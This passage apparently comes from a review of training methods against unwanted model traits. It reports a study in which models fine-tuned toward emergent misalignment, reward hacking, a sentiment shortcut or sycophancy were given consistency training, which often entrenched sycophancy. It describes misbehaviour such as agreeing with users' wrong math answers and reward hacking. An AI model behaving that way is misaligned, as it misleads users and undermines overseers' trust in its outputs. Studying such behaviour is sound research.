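A developer who knows that the training data is sycophantic, meaning that the assistant in it agrees with users whether or not they are right, can start with an instruction, which takes almost no effort to add. Nobody could have written such an instruction for emergent misalignment before it was discovered, and GRASP is the only one of the four methods that might have helped then. Even so, the developer would have had to ask the model about topics other than code to find the problem or to check that GRASP had solved it.

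### When consistency training entrenches a shortcut

Consistency training also works without a description of the unwanted trait. It trains a model to give similar responses to related prompts, or to the same prompt across several attempts, often using the model's own answers as training targets. This could help if the model uses a shortcut only for some wordings of a prompt, but it could also reinforce a shortcut that the model uses every time.

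In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows how often the misbehavior decreased.

| Behavior learned first | Runs in which it decreased |
| --- | --- |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Relying on a restaurant review's topic to judge its sentiment | 50% |
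| Sycophancy | 25% |

The sycophantic models had learned to agree with users' answers to math problems instead of checking them, because every answer users proposed in the training data was right. After consistency training, most of these models agreed with wrong answers even more often.

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is harder to remove than reward hacking because a sycophantic model tends to praise and agree in much the same way every time, while reward hacking takes many forms. How a method picks its training targets also seems to matter, since training on the model's single most likely answer, with no scoring or selection, did not increase sycophancy. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with consistency training, but they started from models that usually answered neutral prompts honestly. If a model's answers to neutral prompts are already sycophantic, training it to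 answer other prompts the same way spreads the sycophancy.

The evidence doesn't show that consistency training entrenches shortcuts in general. The training had no systematic effect on the restaurant-review shortcut, and the increase in sycophancy came mostly from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In the Llama comparison, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base models and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned ones. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model again afterward.
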